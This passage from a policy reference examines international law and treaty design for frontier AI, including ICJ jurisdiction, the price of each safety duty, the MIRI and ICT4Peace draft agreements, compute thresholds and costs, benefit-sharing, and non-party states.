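The claimant also needs standing, meaning a legal interest of its own. A state whose hospitals had lost power would have it. A state that had suffered no harm would have to show that the duty was owed to the international community as a whole, or to all the parties to a treaty. The Gambia relied on the treaty ground when it sued Myanmar in 2019 over the alleged genocide against the Rohingya. The Gambia was not the victim, but both countries were parties to the Genocide Convention, and the Court let the case proceed. No AI treaty provides a similar basis for a claim, and the Court's reasons for letting every state object to climate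 harm depend on the atmosphere being a global commons.

Standing cannot make up for a lack of consent to the Court's jurisdiction. In 1995 Portugal argued that Australia had violated the rights of the people of East Timor by making a treaty with Indonesia about the territory's seabed. The Court agreed that the duty to respect self-determination is owed to everyone, but it refused to decide the case because it would first have had to judge Indonesia, which had not consented. The same problem would arise if one state sued another for hosting a data centre and the claim depended on proving that the American government had failed to supervise the developer.

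An advisory opinion avoids most of these obstacles, since no state has to consent to it. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly or the Security Council may ask the Court any legal question, while UN agencies may ask only about matters within their own fields. The Court declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because it fell outside the agency's field, but answered a similar question from the Assembly.

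The Assembly had asked for that opinion in December 1994 by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. It split in much the same way over AI in November 2026, so it could send the Court a question about AI despite being divided. It might ask what states must do under international law to prevent frontier models developed within their jurisdiction from causing serious harm to other states. This wording would bring in the duties of prevention and cooperation without assuming that a customary rule specific to AI exists.

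But if the Assembly is divided over a request, the Court may be divided in its answer. In the nuclear weapons opinion, the judges split seven to seven on the hardest question, whether a state could use the weapons when its survival was at stake, and said that they could not reach a definite conclusion. The request for the climate opinion, by contrast, passed by consensus, and the Court's answer was unanimous. Even so, when the Assembly voted in May 2026 to back the climate opinion, 141 states voted in favour and eight voted against, including the United States and Russia, according to allAfrica (2026).

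Asking the Court for an opinion early also carries a risk. It might find that the duty of prevention covers physical harm and leave other kinds of harm undecided, which would strengthen governments that deny any obligation over purely digital harm. The climate opinion took 28 months, long enough for AI developers to release several generations of models. In that case, the judges could draw on decades of scientific reports that governments had approved. By contrast, the UN's panel on AI had existed for less than a year when states met in Geneva.

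## Which duties over frontier AI would need something in return?

States could probably agree to report AI accidents, consult one another and supervise their developers without sharing any benefits, because these duties fall mainly on the states where frontier developers work and require very little of other countries. A limit on training is harder to agree on, and how much states would want in return depends on where the limit begins. A limit at 10²⁶ FLOP would restrict a handful of states, but at 10²⁴ FLOP nearly every country would lose the option of building a large model of its own, and many would want something in return.

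Countries without frontier laboratories are likely to ask for technology, money or a vote in return. Rival AI powers are more likely to ask for proof that the other side is complying, which may mean admitting inspectors. So a treaty could include international control as a check between rivals even if it offered other countries no benefits.

### Warnings, consultations and test results

A duty to report incidents would bind every party, but most reports would come from states with leading developers or large data centres. Those states would give up some secrecy and perhaps some reputation. Other countries would receive warnings and lose nothing, so they would have no more reason to ask for something in return than they had with the duty to report nuclear accidents. The United States and China would have to take part, because reports from other countries could not replace theirs. Each would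 expect the other to report as well, which a treaty could easily require.

A duty to consult delays the state of origin, so governments would probably argue about how long the delay should be and have little reason to argue about money.

Sharing safety information is riskier, because a rival could put some test results to military use. A government that hands them over will want equally useful results back, and a promise of confidentiality. Countries without frontier laboratories have little to trade, but under this duty they would only be receiving information. That would change if a treaty made them supply something developers could sell, such as detailed records of attacks on their hospitals. If a company used the records to build a commercial security product, these countries could ask for a share of the benefits, as Indonesia did with its virus samples.

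### Supervision without benefits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023 and proposes another, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. Public evaluators would examine a model's inner workings at intervals during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities and report compute use. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

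None of the listed provisions gives any country a benefit, although Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty may need incentives and consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising. The omission is reasonable if countries only have to supervise developers, since a country with none above the threshold would have very little to do. But the treaty could not work without the United States and China, and each would want to know that the other's audits were real.

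The proposal gives that task to a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. The institutes would set the threshold and decide which risks are unacceptable, and an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. How much foreign control this involves depends on which institute does the testing. An institute may be able to examine a model in depth only if the developer is in its own country. The others would then have to accept its results, which would leave most power with the home state. But if Chinese evaluators could stop an American training run, Washington would surely see it as the kind of foreign authority over AI that it has rejected at the UN.

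Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the institutes because the science is still developing. A government would want to know the number before deciding whether to join, since it determines whether the treaty will ever apply to its own companies and universities.

### Secret weights and published weights

A duty to protect secret model weights against theft would bind the states whose developers have weights worth stealing. Those developers would have to spend money and accept some inconvenience, but they already have a commercial reason to do much of what the duty would require. Other countries would lose nothing. Every state with a frontier developer would need to accept the duty, because a thief will choose the least protected copy.

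A duty not to publish dangerous weights would require more in return. Chinese companies release several of their leading models with open weights, which anybody can download and adapt. Countries without frontier laboratories already get these models for free, so they could reasonably ask for a substitute if a broad ban on publication took that access away. China would also have to agree, even though its companies gain users and influence by publishing.

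The duty would need much less in return if it covered only models that tests had shown could help people make weapons. Most users want a model for translation, farming advice or office work, and safer models can do those jobs.

### How far does a training threshold reach?

The most detailed draft of a training limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor it above 10²² FLOP, and register every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips.

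In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) proposes a far higher threshold, between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

A small unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. These estimates assume that each H100 performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, roughly 40% of its maximum speed at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and get 7.3 days and two years. On either assumption, the cluster's owner would find it impractical to reach the ban.

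The table uses the slower rate and a period of 90 days for each developer. The prices cover only the chips, which cost about $500,000 for 16 in 2025.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Approximate cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues, for monitoring | 3 or 4 | $100,000 |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues, for a ban | 320 | $10 million |
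| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act, for extra duties | 3,200 | $100 million |
| 10²⁶ | Stauffacher, lower end | 32,000 | $1 billion |
| 10²⁷ | Stauffacher, upper end | 320,000 | $10 billion |

A developer can also rent chips for three months, which costs much less than buying them. Many universities and medium-sized companies could therefore afford a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only very rich companies and governments could afford one of 10²⁶. Scholefield and colleagues cite a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil with an even lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 would reach in about a month.

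A fixed compute threshold won't cover models of the same ability for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and its developer would need 320 chips instead of 32,000. To keep controlling models of that ability, states would have to lower the threshold until it applied to many more countries. They might agree on a high threshold without paying anyone and then face demands for payment a few years later.

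### The MIRI agreement: two states in control

The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and it restricts research that would make training more efficient. Parties would have 120 days to move their registered clusters into monitored facilities. This duty would apply from about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, according to MIRI's *Summary*, so it would affect many countries.

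The United States and China would control the system. They would be the first members of an executive council that works by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the council's technical staff. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A Brazilian university that wanted to use 10²³ FLOP to train a model on Portuguese legal texts would need approval from both countries unless it received an exemption, and Brazil would have no vote on the rules.

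The main benefit of joining is access to chips. Sales of AI chips between parties would normally be approved, and sales to outsiders refused. Also, only Council members would have to pay for the regular budget. But the draft has no fund for poorer countries, and most of them can already buy at least some AI chips, so joining would mainly protect them from a new embargo.

In one respect the draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because its ban on large training runs would bind the leading powers too. But companies could keep running models they had trained before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the ban, nobody else could build an equivalent from scratch by the same methods, so countries that had none would have good reason to demand guaranteed access to the existing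 ones.

A few smaller states could also ask for something in return, because the draft depends on tracking new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The Dutch government already has access to advanced technology, so it would probably ask for influence, or for compensation if the agreement reduced ASML's sales. Scher and colleagues partly foresee this, since they would let states with particular leverage over AI join the council.

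### The ICT4Peace proposal: a narrow duty with access attached

Stauffacher wants a binding agreement to cover only the loss of human control over a frontier system and the use of advanced AI to cause biological, cyber or military harm. The agreement would apply to models that exceeded the compute threshold and had also shown abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. States would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as testing methods and incident reports, and would otherwise regulate AI as they liked.

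The proposal is much clearer about which models the binding core would cover than about what governments would have to do. It also involves little international control. The UN's scientific panel on AI would regularly review the threshold, which would require a wider mandate than the panel has now, but Stauffacher does not propose an inspectorate.

In exchange, countries without frontier developers would get access to AI. Richer states and development banks would help them adapt open models to local needs, build regional computing centres, and pay for open models that any country could use. Stauffacher compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology, but warns that many developing countries think the nuclear powers never properly kept that promise. He argues that this time access must be "real, funded, and early".

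His example of an open model is Apertus, which two Swiss universities released in 2025 with its weights, data and training methods. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took roughly 6×10²⁴ FLOP. That is far below the threshold in the ICT4Peace agreement but well above the level at which MIRI's would ban training, so other countries could train a similar model only under the ICT4Peace agreement.

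Stauffacher also compares his binding core to the rules for the world's most important banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on extra requirements for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left other banks mostly to national law. This is a good precedent for a narrow agreement, but it doesn't support his claim that such an agreement needs benefit-sharing. The countries with the largest banks accepted the standards without offering poorer countries a share of the banks' profits. The standards of the Basel Committee, the regulators' main international forum, are also not legally binding.

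### The price of each duty

The table is this reference's own analysis. It assumes that governments would bargain over AI roughly as they did over reactors, chemicals and viruses.

| Safety duty | Who is mainly bound | What they give up | Who must take part | Likely price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify incidents | States with developers or large data centres | Some secrecy and reputation | The United States and China | The same promise from others |
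| Consult | States with developers | Time | The state of origin | None |
| Share safety information | States with developers | Commercial and military secrets | The United States and China | Equally useful information, kept confidential |
| Assess and supervise developers | States with developers | Freedom to let companies set the pace | The United States and China | Proof that rivals do the same |
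| Secure secret weights | States with developers | Money and convenience | Every state with a frontier developer | Some proof that rivals do the same |
| Keep dangerous weights unpublished | States whose companies publish them | Users and influence, while other countries lose free models | China above all | Access to safer models |
| Limit training above 10²⁶ FLOP | A few states | A chance to lead | The United States and China | Inspection or other strict checks |
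| Limit training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nearly all states | The option of building a large model | The same two, the chipmaking states, and eventually any state with a few hundred chips | Benefits, and a share of control |

The least certain entry is the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP. France, India or one of the Gulf states may have no model that large and still hope to build one. They might see the limit as a permanent barrier and ask for access, even though it would not affect anything they do now. A temporary limit, or one that a developer could exceed after proving its model was safe, would give them less reason to object.

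### What could the developer states offer?

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, divides the possible benefits into resources, access and financial proceeds (Clare, Manning and Dennis, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*).

**Resources** are what a country needs to develop its own AI, such as compute, data, training for engineers and information about how to build models. Governments could share a computing centre, much as European states share the particle physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. Sharing resources does the most for countries that want to stop depending on foreign technology. It also conflicts most obviously with a safety treaty, because a country can use the same chips to build useful or dangerous models.

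**Access** means letting people in other countries use existing systems. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, and governments could help foreign customers pay. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse dangerous requests and close a customer's account. But the developer or its government can also cut off a whole country. In June 2026, the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. A country that gave up training in exchange for access would need a guarantee that it wouldn't be cut off.

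Companies could share **financial proceeds** by giving away profits above an agreed level, or an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Sharing money carries the least risk of spreading dangerous technology directly, and recipients can spend it on what they need most. But the companies and their governments will be reluctant to give it up, and it does not give a country any say in how AI develops.

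Clare and colleagues warn that wider access to advanced systems and development resources could lead to misuse, including biological weapons, and intensify competition between developers. The danger is greatest with model weights. A state that received a copy could remove the model's safeguards, pass the weights on or have them stolen, and the original developer could not prevent this. Sharing a dangerous model's weights in return for accepting a duty to keep such weights secure would defeat the duty's purpose.

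States can share compute more safely than weights because the chips stay in one place. A shared centre could keep its machines under the same monitoring as everyone else's. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one, so a centre with slow connections could run existing models for many users but would be poorly suited to training a large new one. Scher and colleagues propose limiting connection speeds as a way to verify that nobody is training in secret. These limits could also make compute safer to give away, although people could still misuse whatever model the centre ran.

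Adapting an existing model is another fairly cheap benefit. Stauffacher argues that it gives developing countries most of the value of a national model at a fraction of the cost. Further training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of local text takes about 4×10²⁰ FLOP, which is below even the MIRI monitoring threshold. A country could therefore accept a very strict limit and still adapt models to its own languages and laws. But people can also use further training to remove a model's safeguards, so the starting model would have to be one whose misuse could not cause a catastrophe.

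Benefit-sharing may also be worth less than its supporters expect. Clare and colleagues point out that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling quickly. If the market will deliver most of the benefits anyway, a promise to share them is a weak incentive. But a guarantee of continued supply could be valuable to a government that fears a future embargo.

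### Can the developer states go first?

Stauffacher claims that no binding regime on extreme risks will gain broad support unless the same agreement includes access to the technology. Otherwise, he argues, most governments would think that the countries with the technology were "pulling up the ladder behind them". Demand for access was evident in November 2026, when Brazil, Egypt and India were among the states that voted for a UN draft stressing technology transfer.

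Supporters of a smaller agreement reply that they do not need broad support at first. Scholefield and colleagues report that the campaign group PauseAI puts the United States and China first and the European Union next. MIRI likewise presents its draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. The two governments would begin by tracking chips at home and making a joint declaration, then open secure channels, warn each other of major training runs and test methods of inspection. They would accept binding limits only after these steps, and would ask nothing of other countries until then.

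The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages. Two states can bind themselves by treaty without offering a third anything in return. But a two-state limit would not work for long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that the two states would soon need other countries' cooperation, and those countries could then demand something in return.

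If governments insist on settling access first, they could spend years arguing about it while no safety duty is in force, as has happened with the Pandemic Agreement. If the United States and China go first, they may design a system that suits them and present it to other countries as finished. Those countries would have good reason to distrust it, particularly if they had to obey inspectors from the two states that already owned the best models.

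The developer states should probably be the first to accept duties on reporting, supervision and security, and a training limit with a high threshold, because they are the ones giving something up. Their treaty could also bar them from extending the limit to smaller models in other countries until they have negotiated terms with those countries. This would let the first duties take effect quickly without forcing later members to accept whatever the founders had decided.

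### States outside the treaty

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, under both Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and customary law. Under Article 35, a state that is not a party to a treaty takes on an obligation from it only by accepting that obligation expressly and in writing. If the United States and China agreed to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a company in the United Arab Emirates could still train models above that limit, and its government would not be in breach of the agreement. The duty of prevention would still apply to that government, but it sets no FLOP limit.

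The parties could make it harder for the company to continue by blocking chip exports to it and forbidding their own cloud companies to serve it, wherever the machines are. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal that would go further, in which states certified as meeting international standards would restrict trade in AI products with states that do not meet them. Such restrictions may conflict with trade agreements, although those usually contain exceptions for national security. The restrictions put pressure on states outside the treaty to join, but do not legally bind them to it.

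Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but most states do not recognise it as a state, and China would object to it joining an AI agreement as one. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could bring its chip factories under an AI agreement without settling its status.

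The MIRI draft goes too far in authorising parties to take "Protective Actions" against any state trying to develop superintelligence, including states that have not joined. As a last resort, these could include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The parties would agree not to regard such a strike as aggression, but they cannot waive the rights of a state that has not joined. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty.

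Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, and argue that a state may have to act early because the danger develops quickly. But Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an armed attack. Some governments accept that a state may respond when an attack is imminent, but a training run is not an attack, even if the resulting system might one day be extremely dangerous. The lawful way to impose a training limit on an unwilling state would be a binding Security Council decision, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

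A party could also become an outsider by leaving. Under the draft, it would have to give 12 months' notice and, before the notice expired, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This requirement is lawful because the party would still be bound during that year. But a government that had decided to build a forbidden model would have little reason to obey, and countries thinking of joining would notice that they could not leave with the hardware they had brought in.
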